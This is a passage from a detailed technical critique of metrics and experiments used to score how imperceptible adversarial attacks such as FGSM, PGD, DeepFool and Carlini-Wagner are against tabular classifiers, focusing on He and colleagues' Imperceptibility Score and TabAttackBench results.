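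If this reading is correct, the reported rates measure what the definition describes, but they need to be compared with the rate for unaltered records. On Adult, DeepFool's 20% outlier rate against the FTTransformer would be only about four percentage points above that base rate. Carlini-Wagner's 14% against the same model would be slightly below it, so the attack would have made the records look slightly more ordinary.

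The sensitivity figures do not match their formula, which divides each change by the column's standard deviation. A column scaled to run from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles each change. On Higgs, a physics data set with 28 numerical columns, FGSM with a budget of 0.3 has an average ℓ2 distance of 1.294. Since no change exceeds 0.3, the changes must add up to at least 1.294²/0.3, or about 5.6, and sensitivity must be at least 11.2. He and colleagues report 0.18. Averaging over the 28 features instead of summing would still give at least 0.40. The reported figures are therefore some other quantity, unless the standard deviations come from data on a different scale.

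Sparsity has a different problem, because even a rounding error in the seventh decimal place counts as a changed feature. In the results table, Carlini-Wagner altered 99.9% of the features in jm1 when attacking the logistic regression, with an average distance of 0.0000. In the text, He and colleagues give the share for the same case as about 0%. Both figures could be right if the attack's arithmetic changed the last digits of every value and only one of the two calculations used a tolerance. A sparsity score needs a stated tolerance, such as one unit of the precision in which the bank stores the feature.

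### Switching a category

With one-hot encoding, switching a category, for example from "single" to "married", changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The ℓ1 distance is 2, the ℓ2 distance is √2 ≈ 1.41 and the number of changed columns is 2. These numbers are the same for every pair of categories, so replacing a bachelor's degree with a master's counts as the same size of change as replacing no schooling with a doctorate. Raising an applicant's age from the youngest in the data to the oldest gives a distance of only 1.

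Sensitivity leaves categories out, so it stays at zero even if an attacker changes an applicant's job, marital status and education together.

Changing a category adds a lot of ℓ2 distance, which steers attacks away from categorical features. He et al. give this as the reason their attacks mostly left the one-hot columns unchanged. They found that DeepFool changed 40–74% of the numerical features but at most 0.4% of the categorical columns when it attacked neural networks. The encoding therefore accounts for part of the low sparsity that an attack achieves on a table with many categories.

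A bounded attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 cannot move any column from 0 to 1, so it can only produce in-between values, such as 0.7 for "single" and 0.3 for "married", which no real record contains. The number of altered columns shows that this happened in the benchmark. He and colleagues report that PGD altered about half of the categorical columns in each of the three data sets that have categories. Switching all eight categorical features in Adult, at two columns each, would alter only 16 of the 99 one-hot columns, or 16%. The most that valid switches could alter is 32% for COMPAS and 29% for Electricity, a data set on electricity prices.

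They suggest that PGD's projection step suits it to the discrete space of one-hot columns. The number of altered columns contradicts this, because most of them cannot belong to a completed switch from one category to another. A more likely cause is PGD's random start, which nudges every column up or down. If the software clips negative values to 0, about half of the columns that were 0 keep a small positive value. The distances are also consistent with partial changes. When FGSM attacked the logistic regression on Adult, it altered about 45 of the 105 columns. Moving 45 columns by 0.3 each gives an ℓ2 distance of 2.0, and the reported average is 1.96.

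### Why the covariance matrix has no inverse

Deviation needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when every category of a feature has its own one-hot column. Suppose half of a bank's customers own their home and half rent. The "rent" column is always 1 minus the "own" column, so both have a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is −0.25. The determinant is 0.25 × 0.25 − (−0.25)² = 0, and inverting the matrix would require dividing by it. The same happens with any number of categories, because a feature's columns always add up to 1, so their sum has no variance.

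Analysts have several ways around this. They can drop one column per feature, use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores any direction in which the data never vary, or add a tiny number to each variance so that the determinant is no longer zero. For a valid record, it makes almost no difference which one they choose. For an invalid record, it makes an enormous difference. The table gives the deviation for a homeowner whose record changes to "rent", and for one whose "own" column stays at 1 while "rent" rises to 0.3:

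| Repair | Complete switch from own to rent | "Own" 1 and "rent" 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the "rent" column | 2.0 | 0 |
| Drop the "own" column | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Pseudo-inverse | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Add 0.000001 to each variance | 2.0 | 212 |

The last column describes an impossible customer, whose score ranges from 0 to 212 depending on the repair used, which has nothing to do with the customer. The attacks in the benchmark produced many such records, so an outlier rate on a data set with categories is hard to interpret without knowing the repair. The rate also depends on the number of degrees of freedom. Adult has 105 columns, but eight are redundant, which leaves 97. At the 5% level, the cut-off for the squared distance is 130 with 105 degrees of freedom and 121 with 97.

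When the repair works as intended, deviation treats categories better than ℓ2 does. If a feature is uncorrelated with the others and two of its categories contain shares p and q of the records, switching between them gives a squared deviation of 1/p + 1/q. The deviation is therefore √4 = 2 for a switch between two categories that each contain 50% of customers, and √102 = 10.1 for a switch from a category with 50% to one with 1%. The reverse switch also gives 10.1, because deviation measures the distance from the original record. A customer who moves from a rare occupation to a common one looks more ordinary afterwards, but gets the same score as one who moves the other way.

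### Gower's distance

He and colleagues list six earlier papers on attacks against tabular models, which handled categorical features in different ways. Ballet and colleagues dropped them, Mathov and colleagues numbered the categories, Chernikova and Oprea used one-hot columns, and Kireev and colleagues also sorted the numerical features into discrete groups. Distances from these papers are therefore not comparable. As a possible remedy, He and colleagues propose a measure for mixed data that John Gower published in 1971.

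Gower's distance gives each feature a score between 0 and 1 and takes the average. For a numerical feature, the score is the change divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. Users can give features different weights.

Suppose the loan application has a fourth feature, housing. Raising income by 10,000 (change A) gives a distance of 0.10/4 = 0.025. Switching housing from "own" to "rent" gives 1/4 = 0.25. Adding more housing categories does not shrink this distance, because housing still counts as one feature. The distance is calculated from the record as a person reads it, before any encoding, and needs no matrix inversion.

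Gower's distance improves only the treatment of categories. If a table has only numerical features, it equals the ℓ1 distance on the min-max scale divided by the number of features, so it adds nothing to proximity. It still depends on extreme records, and it ignores correlations, so changes C and D both score 0.30/4 = 0.075. It also still treats categories only as the same or different. In this example, a switch of category counts ten times as much as an extra 10,000 of income, only because both scales end at 1. Finally, Gower's distance compares the altered record with the original, which a clerk with both versions can do but a loan officer with only one cannot.

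Some of these limits have partial solutions. An analyst can give ordered categories, such as levels of education, numbers that reflect their order. As He and colleagues point out, there are also measures of similarity between categories, including one by Cost and Salzberg from 1993. These measures calculate the distance between two categories from the data. The data can show that two occupations are associated with similar outcomes, but not that a loan officer would confuse them.

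### How the Imperceptibility Score is built

The benchmark by He and colleagues combines the four metrics into one Imperceptibility Score, where lower is meant to be better. The score uses averages over a whole set of altered records: the mean ℓ2 distance, the share of features changed, the outlier rate and the mean sensitivity. It is based on the harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

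The two shares lie between 0 and 1, but the ℓ2 distance and sensitivity have no fixed maximum. In the preprint, He and colleagues therefore replace each value x with ln(x + 1), which barely changes small values (0.10 becomes 0.095) and compresses large ones (20 becomes 3.04). This doesn't put the metrics on a common scale from 0 to 1, because a sensitivity of 2 becomes 1.10, while the worst possible outlier rate, 100%, becomes 0.69.

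They give each metric a weight of 0.25 and print the score as n/(w₁/x₁ + … + w₄/x₄), with n = 4. A weighted harmonic mean has the sum of the weights on top, which is 1 here, so the printed formula gives four times the harmonic mean. In the journal version, He and colleagues correct this by using weights of 1, and switch to min-max scaling. But the scores in their results table are a quarter of what the corrected formula gives. They match 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals, after adding 0.001 to each value, which avoids dividing by zero. If all four scaled metrics are 0.2, the three versions give these scores:

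| Version | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 4 / (sum of 0.25/x) | 0.80 |
| Journal, as printed | 4 / (sum of 1/x) | 0.20 |
| Journal, results table | 1 / (sum of 1/(x + 0.001)) | 0.05 |

A constant factor leaves the ranking of attacks unchanged, but it can change which attacks fall below a fixed threshold. In both versions of the paper, He and colleagues call an attack imperceptible if its score is below 0.181, which they describe as the lowest score of any records altered with random noise. In the journal's results table, random noise scores 0.044 on Adult, and no attack can score above about 0.25. The threshold and the table are on different scales, so readers cannot apply the threshold to the table's scores.

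Min-max scaling also makes each score depend on the other attacks in the comparison. The table shows that He and colleagues divided every ℓ2 distance by 1.9565, the largest in their set, and every sensitivity by 1.0766. Suppose attack X has a scaled proximity of 0.1 and a scaled sensitivity of 0.4, attack Y has 0.3 and 0.15, and both have 0.5 on the other two metrics. The harmonic means are 0.24 for X and 0.29 for Y, so X looks better. Adding a third attack with twice the previous maximum sensitivity halves the scaled sensitivities of X and Y. Their scores become 0.21 and 0.19, so Y now looks better, although neither attack has changed.

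### One good metric hides three bad ones

Using a harmonic mean is the most serious fault. The harmonic mean of four values lies between the smallest value and four times the smallest, so the other three can change the score by at most a factor of four, however large they become.

He and colleagues chose it because it is sensitive to low values, so that "deficiencies in any individual metric have a noticeable impact". That reasoning holds when high values are good. Researchers use the harmonic mean to combine the precision and recall of a search engine, for example, because an engine that does badly on one of them should not get a good score. Here low values are good, so the mean follows the metric on which the attack did best:

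| Attack | Four metrics | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

P is three times worse than Q on three metrics, but its Imperceptibility Score is five times better. The logarithm in the preprint doesn't help, because it barely changes the 0.01.

The benchmark contains real cases. On Adult, against the FTTransformer, He and colleagues report the following scaled values for FGSM and for random noise:

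| | Share of columns changed | Proximity | Sensitivity | Outlier rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.7% | 0.32 | 1.00 | 97% | 0.0385 |
| Random noise | 52% | 0.37 | 0.07 | 20% | 0.0440 |

FGSM gets the better score even though it has the highest sensitivity in the comparison and nearly all its records are outliers. It scores better because it changes only 4.7% of the features, or about five columns, and that share is low only because every one-hot column counts as a feature.

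An attack that changes only categories would score better still. Its sensitivity is zero, so its score, as computed for the results table, cannot exceed 0.001, however it changes the applicant's job or education. An attack that changes nothing scores equally well. When Carlini-Wagner attacked the logistic regression on jm1, its success rate was 19.25%, exactly the share of records that the model got wrong without any attack. It barely changed the records, so its score was 0.0005, close to perfect. Averaging over all altered records gives such failures good scores, so the metrics should cover only the records on which the attack changed a correct answer into a wrong one.

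### Alternatives to a single score

A harmonic mean would put P and Q in the right order if He and colleagues first reversed each metric so that high values were good. Subtracting each value from 1, taking the harmonic mean and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.53 for P and 0.20 for Q. But one metric at its maximum of 1 would then fix the score at 1. Outlier rates of 100% are common for FGSM, BIM and PGD in the benchmark, so most of their scores would tie.

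Reporting the worst of the four metrics has a clearer justification. An attacker who must get past a clerk, a loan officer and an automatic check fails if any one of them notices, so the highest value matters most. This assumes that each metric represents some observer's chance of noticing and that 0.6 means the same on all four scales. Neither assumption has been established. Reporting only the worst value also gives P the same score as an attack with 0.6 on every metric.

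Equal weights are another weakness of any average of the four metrics, because proximity, sensitivity and deviation all measure the size of the same changes. Size therefore gets three quarters of the weight, and the number of changed features gets one quarter. Sensitivity and deviation nearly coincide when the features are uncorrelated.

Reporting all four metrics separately avoids the need for a common scale and weights. Readers interested in side-by-side comparison could look at proximity and sparsity, and those interested in automatic checks could look at the distance from the average. But the attacks could no longer all be ranked in a single order. Q is better than P on three metrics and worse on one, and whether the three matter more than the one depends on the observer. One attack would still rank above another without weights if it were at least as good on all four metrics and better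 on at least one.

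## Experiments that score attacks with the four metrics

Zhipeng He and colleagues have used the four metrics in two sets of experiments, one in the 2024 study that introduced them and one in the benchmark *TabAttackBench*. In both, they trained standard models on public data sets, altered records with published attacks and averaged the scores. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which search for a small change, mostly scored better than FGSM, BIM and PGD, which work within a fixed perturbation budget. In the benchmark, DeepFool ranked first because it also fooled the models often. The ranking depends partly on what each attack was designed to do, the budgets and how the averages treat failed attacks.

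### How the experiments worked

| | 2024 study | *TabAttackBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets | 5: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Diabetes, Breast Cancer | 11: Adult, COMPAS, Electricity, Higgs, house_16H, jm1, Breast Cancer, white wine, red wine, phoneme, MiniBooNE |
| Models | Logistic regression, linear support vector machine, multilayer perceptron | Logistic regression, multilayer perceptron, TabTransformer, FTTransformer |
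| Attacks | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, LowProFool | FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner |
| Baseline | None | Random noise |
| Budget for FGSM, BIM and PGD | 0.3 | Several from 0.01 to 1, then 0.3 for the comparison |
| Measure of deviation | Average Mahalanobis distance | Outlier rate |

The data sets range from 569 records (Breast Cancer) to a million (Higgs). In both studies, He and colleagues set aside a fifth of each data set and attacked only those records. A linear support vector machine, like logistic regression, separates two classes with a flat boundary. TabTransformer and FTTransformer are neural networks that use attention, a mechanism that lets the weight of one feature depend on the values of the others.

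He and colleagues left out tree-based models such as XGBoost because all the attacks need a gradient, although they note that these models perform well on tables. They also left out two attacks that try to keep records plausible. Mathov and colleagues had not released the code for theirs, and the one by Chernikova and Oprea needs expert rules that the public data sets lack. LowProFool was the only attack designed for tables, and it ran on just two data sets because it cannot handle categorical features. The results on the other data sets describe only image attacks applied to tables, and an attacker who knows the data could do better.

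### What counts as a success

In the 2024 study, DeepFool's success rates were between 73% and 98%, and FGSM and PGD came close to those rates. Carlini-Wagner's ranged from 5% to 91%. He and colleagues scored an attack only if it succeeded on at least 30% of records, which excluded Carlini-Wagner against the linear support vector machine on all five data sets.

The success rates are easier to interpret next to the accuracy of the models. These are the figures for the linear support vector machine:

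| Data set | Error rate without attack | Carlini-Wagner success | Accuracy without attack | DeepFool success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14.7% | 14.8% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| German Credit | 19.5% | 18.2% | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| COMPAS | 20.0% | 20.8% | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| Diabetes | 23.4% | 25.8% | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| Breast Cancer | 2.6% | 4.7% | 97.4% | 98.4% |

Carlini-Wagner's success rate is close to the model's error rate, and DeepFool's is close to the model's accuracy, as expected if Carlini-Wagner changed almost none of the model's answers and DeepFool changed almost all of them. An attack counts as successful whenever the model's final answer is wrong, so one that changes no answers has a success rate equal to the error rate. With two classes, an attack that changes every answer also corrects the model's mistakes, so it succeeds only on the inputs the model originally got right, and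 its success rate equals the model's accuracy.

So a success rate of 85% on Adult is practically the maximum. The 30% threshold is also easier to meet than it looks, because an attack that leaves every input unchanged already has a success rate of about 20% on German Credit.

The benchmark seems to count successes differently. On Electricity, He and colleagues report success rates close to 100% against models with 66% to 76% accuracy. This is possible only if records that the model already misclassified stayed misclassified and counted as successes. The same success rate can therefore mean different things in the two studies.

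Some differences in the 2024 study also rest on very few records. The success rates on Breast Cancer all fit whole numbers out of 64, such as 63 (98.44%) and 62 (96.88%), although He and colleagues had set aside 114 records. The rates for Diabetes and German Credit fit 128 and 192 records. The software probably processed records in batches of 64 and dropped incomplete batches. With 64 records, DeepFool's lead over FGSM against the logistic regression on Breast Cancer would be one patient.

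### Scores in the 2024 study

Nearly all the attacks changed nearly all the numerical features. On Breast Cancer, every attack that passed the 30% threshold changed an average of 29.8 to 30.0 of the 30 features. On Diabetes, the average was between 7.4 and 8 out of 8. On the three data sets with categorical features, the attacks mostly changed the numerical features and left the categorical ones unchanged. On COMPAS, which has four numerical features, the average number of changed features was between 3.8 and 4.0.

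Sparsity therefore hardly distinguishes the attacks, because none of them is designed to change few features. FGSM changes every feature whose gradient is not exactly zero, except those already at the edge of their range. A clerk comparing the altered record with the original would find almost every number changed, whichever attack was used. He and colleagues mention the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, which concentrates on the most influential features, but did not test it.

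The other metrics vary more. The table below shows how the attacks on the logistic regression scored on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The best value in each row is in bold, and PGD scored the same as FGSM.

| | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80.7% | 72.4% | **81.3%** |
| Features changed | **4.31** | 5.01 | 4.65 |
| Proximity (ℓ2) | **0.584** | 0.623 | 0.644 |
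| Proximity (ℓ∞) | **0.300** | 0.415 | 0.336 |
| Deviation | **0.152** | 0.154 | 0.211 |
| Sensitivity | 1.117 | 1.067 | **0.977** |

FGSM is best on sparsity, deviation and both measures of proximity, but worst on sensitivity, where DeepFool is best. This is probably because DeepFool changed some categorical features, which adds to its ℓ2 distance but not to its sensitivity. Against the multilayer perceptron on the same data, DeepFool's ℓ2 distance was almost twice that of FGSM (1.13 against 0.59), but its sensitivity was slightly lower (1.09 against 1.14). Someone who checks every field of the application would notice a changed category, so DeepFool's lower sensitivity is not much help in judging whether that person would miss the alteration.

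PGD and FGSM scored the same because the model is linear. The gradient points in the same direction everywhere, so ten small steps end up where one large step does.

### Attacks score well on what they minimise

Against the logistic regression and the multilayer perceptron, Carlini-Wagner had the lowest ℓ2 distance on every data set except German Credit. Against the linear support vector machine, DeepFool had the lowest on all five data sets. He and colleagues conclude that the three unbounded attacks are less perceptible overall than FGSM and PGD.

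Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool were set to minimise the ℓ2 distance, so a low ℓ2 distance mainly shows that the minimisation worked. FGSM moves every feature by 0.3 even if 0.05 would have fooled the model, so its ℓ∞ distance was 0.3 in all 15 combinations of model and data set. The proximity results also depend on the attack settings, since He and colleagues tuned each attack for both success and proximity before they measured its proximity.

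LowProFool shows the opposite effect. None of the four metrics uses the weighted distance that it minimises. Against the logistic regression on Diabetes, its ℓ2 distance was 0.75, compared with 0.27 for DeepFool and 0.19 for Carlini-Wagner. He et al. rank LowProFool last of the three unbounded attacks. It might have ranked higher by its own weighted distance, as it did against DeepFool in the German credit experiment by Ballet et al.

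In the 2024 results, DeepFool also appears not to have found the smallest change. On Adult, against the multilayer perceptron, DeepFool and FGSM had almost the same success rate (84.5% and 84.7%), but DeepFool's average ℓ2 distance was 0.96 and FGSM's was 0.57. If DeepFool had found the nearest altered record that fools the model, FGSM could not have found a closer one.

The same thing happened with the logistic regression, where DeepFool should be exact because its formula gives the smallest perturbation that crosses a flat boundary. On Adult, its average distance was 0.64 against the logistic regression and 0.11 against the linear support vector machine, although both models have flat boundaries and an accuracy of 85%. On Breast Cancer, the distances were 1.70 and 0.39.

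A likely cause is that DeepFool used the logistic regression's probability instead of the weighted sum behind it. The probability flattens out as it approaches 0 or 1. Suppose the weighted sum is 4, or a probability of 98.2%, and the boundary is at 0, or 50%. The probability there changes by only 0.018 for each unit of the sum, so a straight-line estimate from that slope would lower the sum by 27 instead of the 4 needed. In the benchmark, He and colleagues applied DeepFool to the models' raw scores, which avoids the problem. If this explanation is right, DeepFool's 2024 scores against the logistic regression and the multilayer perceptron understate how subtle the attack can be.

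### Scores in the benchmark

On the eight numerical data sets in the benchmark, FGSM, BIM and PGD again changed 80% to 100% of the features. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool changed a smaller share of the features than in 2024. DeepFool changed 17% to 24% on Higgs, and Carlini-Wagner changed 5% to 28% on MiniBooNE, a physics data set with 50 features. On Breast Cancer, however, every attack changed more than 80%.

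The largest differences between the attacks are in the outlier rates. The ranges below cover the four models:

| Data set | FGSM, BIM and PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | At or near 1.00 | 0.14–0.34 | 0.20–0.46 |
| COMPAS | 1.00 | 0.06–0.09 | 0.22–0.51 |
| Electricity | 0.60–0.88 | 0.02–0.09 | 0.12–0.39 |
| house_16H, a finance data set | Near 1.00 | 0.36–0.65 | 0.38–0.74 |
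| jm1 | 1.00 | 0.16–0.78 | 0.52–0.83 |

An automatic check based on the Mahalanobis distance would therefore flag almost every FGSM, BIM or PGD record on Adult and COMPAS. On COMPAS it would miss more than 90% of the Carlini-Wagner records and half to three quarters of the DeepFool records. This result is plausible because changing every numerical feature by up to 30% of its range is a large change on most tables.

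The lower outlier rates are harder to interpret because He and colleagues give no rate for unaltered records in their discussion. On Adult, that base rate is probably about 16%, so the Carlini-Wagner rates of 14% to 34% range from no effect to about twice the base rate.

On Breast Cancer, even Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool had outlier rates of 0.67 to 0.93, which He and colleagues attribute to a tightly clustered data set. Correlation between the features probably contributes. The data include the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, so a small increase in the radius with no change in the perimeter describes an impossible shape. Such a change has a small ℓ2 distance but a large Mahalanobis distance. Without the outlier rate for unaltered records, it is unclear how much of the 0.67 to 0.93 comes from the attacks.

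An attack's settings can make a model look more robust than it is. When BIM attacked the FTTransformer on MiniBooNE, its success rate fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget rose, even though a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. The drop disappeared when He and colleagues reduced the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20. With the default settings, BIM had probably overshot the region where the model makes mistakes.

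### Different budgets behind the distances

In the benchmark, He and colleagues first looked for the budget at which each attack's success rate levelled off, separately for each model and data set. They found that 0.3 was the most common value for FGSM, BIM and PGD, and say that they used it for all comparisons of imperceptibility. Several of the distances in their discussion are too large for that. At that budget, the ℓ2 distance cannot exceed 0.3 × √n for a table with n columns:

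| Data set and model | Columns | Largest possible ℓ2 at a budget of 0.3 | ℓ2 reported for PGD | Budget at which PGD levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, multilayer perceptron | 105 | 3.07 | 4.42 | 1 |
| COMPAS, FTTransformer | 58 | 2.28 | 3.14 | 1 |
| Breast Cancer, FTTransformer | 30 | 1.64 | 2.11 | 1 |
| White wine, logistic regression | 11 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| Phoneme (speech sounds), logistic regression | 5 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 1 |

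The discussion probably uses the separate budget for each model, since the distances fit the budgets in the last column. The journal's results table seems to use a budget of 0.3 throughout. It gives an average distance of 1.294 for FGSM on Higgs, while the discussion gives no more than 0.25. FGSM levelled off on Higgs at a budget of 0.07 for all four models.

The attacks' unequal budgets undermine some of the conclusions. On Breast Cancer, PGD's distance against the FTTransformer was 2.11 and BIM's was 0.34. In the preprint, He and colleagues suggest that PGD's search method can make the distance "explode". But PGD had a budget of 1 and BIM had a budget of 0.1, so the budgets alone allow a tenfold difference in distance.

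On house_16H, FGSM, BIM and PGD had distances of 0.91 to 0.95 against the logistic regression and TabTransformer, but only 0.29 to 0.36 against the other two models. The attack budgets were 0.3 for the first two models and 0.1 for the other two, which alone would produce a threefold difference. He et al. see the difference in distances as a sign that the model's architecture matters. It may still matter indirectly, because it affects how large a budget the attack needs.

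The same problem affects sensitivity. FGSM scored 0.13 against the logistic regression on Adult and 3.37 against TabTransformer, the highest value on any data set with categorical features. He and colleagues conclude that a complex architecture can magnify changes to features with a narrow distribution. But FGSM's budget was 0.3 for the logistic regression and 1 for TabTransformer, and a budget of 1 lets it push a feature from any value to the end of its range.

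A single budget would not make the comparison fair, because an attacker who wanted to go unnoticed would choose the smallest budget that works. A budget of 0.3 is more than four times what FGSM needed on Higgs, and three times what it needed against the three neural networks on Electricity. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool also adjust the size of the change to each record, while FGSM applies the same limit to all of them.

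### Why DeepFool ranked first

To rank the attacks, He and colleagues plotted each one's success rate against its Imperceptibility Score. An attack counts as effective if its success rate is above 65.9%, the highest rate that random noise achieved, and as imperceptible if its score is below 0.181. These two thresholds divide the plot into four regions.

Most DeepFool results were effective and imperceptible. Carlini-Wagner results formed two imperceptible clusters, one effective and one that rarely succeeded. FGSM, BIM and PGD were effective but perceptible, and noise was neither effective nor imperceptible.

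An attack's vertical position in this plot depends on a score that follows its best metric, and the thresholds are also a problem. The noise baseline had a budget of 1, while FGSM, BIM and PGD had 0.3, so the comparison is not like for like. A single success threshold is harder to reach on some data sets than on others. The logistic regression gets 36% of Higgs records wrong without any attack but only 6% of Breast Cancer records, so an attack on Breast Cancer has to change many more answers to reach 65.9%.

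He and colleagues also correlated success rates with the metrics. For DeepFool, higher success went with a lower ℓ2 distance (a correlation of −0.54) and lower sensitivity (−0.43). For the other four attacks, the average correlation between success and the metrics was positive, between 0.17 and 0.27. They conclude that DeepFool is efficient and that the trade-off between success and imperceptibility depends on the attack.

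But a negative correlation across data sets can arise without any difference in the attack, because some models are easier to fool than others. DeepFool needs smaller changes and succeeds more often when most records lie near the decision boundary than when they lie far from it. The correlation therefore does not show that DeepFool alters any given record more subtly when it succeeds.

Many of the correlations are also weak. If each of the 44 combinations of data set and model is one point, a correlation must be above about 0.30 or below about −0.30 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. DeepFool's correlations with ℓ2 and sensitivity meet this threshold, but its correlations with the outlier rate (−0.21) and the Imperceptibility Score (−0.21) do not. The average correlation for each attack counts the four metrics twice, because it includes both the metrics and the Imperceptibility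 Score calculated from them.

Ranking DeepFool first is therefore a reasonable summary of the plot, but it does not show that a person would miss DeepFool's changes. Up to half of the COMPAS records that DeepFool altered were outliers, and no one looked at the records to judge whether they seemed altered.

### Failed attacks can look subtle

The averages in both studies include the records that did not fool the model, so an attack that barely changes a record when it fails gets a lower average distance with each failure.

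In the 2024 study, the clearest example of an attack that scores well on proximity but often fails is Carlini-Wagner against the multilayer perceptron on the Adult dataset. Its average ℓ2 distance was 0.19, about a fifth of DeepFool's 0.96, but it succeeded only 45% of the time, compared with 85% for DeepFool.

Carlini-Wagner changed hardly any of the linear support vector machine's answers, and its average distance against that model on Adult was 0.0006. This suggests that the attack barely changes the input when it fails. If its failures against the multilayer perceptron were equally small, we can estimate the distance of its successful changes.

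The multilayer perceptron gets 14.8% of the records wrong without an attack and 45.2% wrong under Carlini-Wagner. If the attack left all of the originally wrong answers alone, it changed the answers for 45.2% − 14.8% = 30.4% of all records. If it corrected all of them, it changed 45.2% + 14.8% = 60.0%. Dividing the unrounded average distance of 0.187 by these shares gives an average of 0.31 to 0.61 for the records whose answers changed. DeepFool's 0.96 is 1.6 to 3.1 times as large, instead of 5 times. FGSM's average distance of 0.57 lies within Carlini-Wagner's range of 0.31 to 0.61.

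Even an average over successful changes is not a fair comparison, because the attacks succeed on different records. A weaker attack tends to succeed on records near the boundary, where small changes are enough. In this invented example, attack X fails on the two difficult records and leaves them unchanged, while attack Y succeeds on all four:

| Record | ℓ2 distance for X | ℓ2 distance for Y |
|---|---|---|
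| 1 (easy) | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 (easy) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 (difficult) | 0 (failed) | 0.90 |
| 4 (difficult) | 0 (failed) | 1.10 |
| Average over all records | 0.075 | 0.60 |
| Average over each attack's successes | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Average over records 1 and 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

X looks eight times as subtle as Y over all records and four times as subtle over each attack's successes. On the two records where both attacks succeeded, Y's changes are only a third larger than X's.

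A fair comparison would run every attack on each record that the model classifies correctly. It would then compare the metrics record by record, but only where all the attacks succeeded, and state how many records that leaves out. This requires results for individual records, which can't be recovered from each attack's averages. For FGSM, BIM and PGD, it also requires the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each record. He et al. ran these attacks at budgets from 0.01 to 1, so most of the necessary runs already exist.

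Comparing attacks only on the records where they all succeed leaves out the difficult records. Reporting the share of records that each attack can alter successfully within a given distance avoids this problem. Within a distance of 0.25, X and Y both succeed on half of the records, but within 1.10, Y succeeds on all of them and X still on half. This measure counts a failed attack as a failure at every distance, not as a distance of zero.

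The 30% threshold in the 2024 study removes the most extreme cases but does not solve the problem, because it keeps Carlini-Wagner's 45% on Adult. The benchmark has no such threshold. On phoneme, Carlini-Wagner had an average distance of zero against the logistic regression, and He and colleagues report in the preprint that it changed 0% of the features, which means its records were identical to the originals. They nevertheless describe its records across the models as "exceptionally close".

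### Do the scores match the formulas?

Some published scores are lower than their formulas allow. One is the sensitivity for Higgs in the journal's results table. Others are in the preprint's discussion, where FGSM, BIM and PGD have ℓ2 distances of at least 0.19. Their sensitivity should be at least twice that, 0.38, but He and colleagues report at most 0.03.

If the software averaged over the 28 features instead of summing, that would explain most of the gap but not all of it. The minimum would then be 0.014, which is compatible with 0.03. But the budget on Higgs was probably 0.07, and if no feature changed by more than that, an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 implies an average of at least 0.064, twice the highest reported value.

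In the 2024 study, averaging seems to explain the sensitivity scores. Against the logistic regression on Diabetes, FGSM had an ℓ2 distance of 0.78 and a budget of 0.3, so its changes add up to at least 0.78²/0.3, or about 2.0. Sensitivity should then be at least 4.1 if it is summed over the features, but He and colleagues report 1.69. If 1.69 is instead the average over the eight features, their typical standard deviation is 0.15 to 0.16, which is realistic for measurements scaled to run from 0 to 1.

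Averaging divides every score in a data set by the same number, so it does not change the order of the attacks within that data set. It does affect comparisons between data sets, because a sum, unlike an average, grows with the number of features.

The deviation scores in the 2024 study have a more serious problem. He and colleagues report a deviation of 0.14 for FGSM on Diabetes, which is too low for its ℓ2 distance of 0.78. The Mahalanobis distance of a change is its ℓ2 distance divided by a standard deviation that depends on the direction of the change, and no direction can have more variance than all the features together. On a scale from 0 to 1, each feature has a variance of at most 0.25, so the eight features in Diabetes have a total variance of at most 2. FGSM's deviation should then be at least 0.78/√2 = 0.55. Even if He and colleagues had instead scaled each feature to a variance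 of 1, it should be at least 0.78/√8 = 0.28.

Even if the software had divided the distance by eight, 0.14 would probably be too low. The sensitivity scores suggest standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.16, so the deviation should be at least about 1.8, and an eighth of that is 0.22. Without that estimate of the standard deviations, the minimum would be 0.07, so 0.14 would be possible in principle.

The reported scores fit better with a different error, in which the software used the covariance matrix V instead of its inverse V⁻¹. The formula would then multiply the ℓ2 distance by the standard deviation of the data in the direction of the change, when it should divide by it. For all the attacks and models on Diabetes that passed the 30% threshold, the reported deviation is 0.16 to 0.19 times the ℓ2 distance, a ratio close to the typical standard deviation of the features.

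This would reverse the metric's purpose. In the loan example, the deviation was 1.05 for change C (older, with a higher income) and 3.16 for change D (older, with a lower income). With V itself, the deviation would be 0.048 for C and 0.033 for D, so D, the unusual application, would get the better score.

The code that He and colleagues published would show which calculation they used. Until someone checks it, the 2024 deviation scores are weak evidence that an attack keeps records within the normal pattern of the data. On Diabetes, the scores rank the attacks in the same order as the ℓ2 distance for all three models, so they add nothing to it there. FGSM's lead on deviation in the German Credit comparison is equally uncertain. The benchmark's outlier rates come from a separate calculation, and the near-total rates for FGSM, BIM and PGD on Adult and COMPAS are consistent with the size of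 the changes those attacks make.

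## Checking altered records against domain rules

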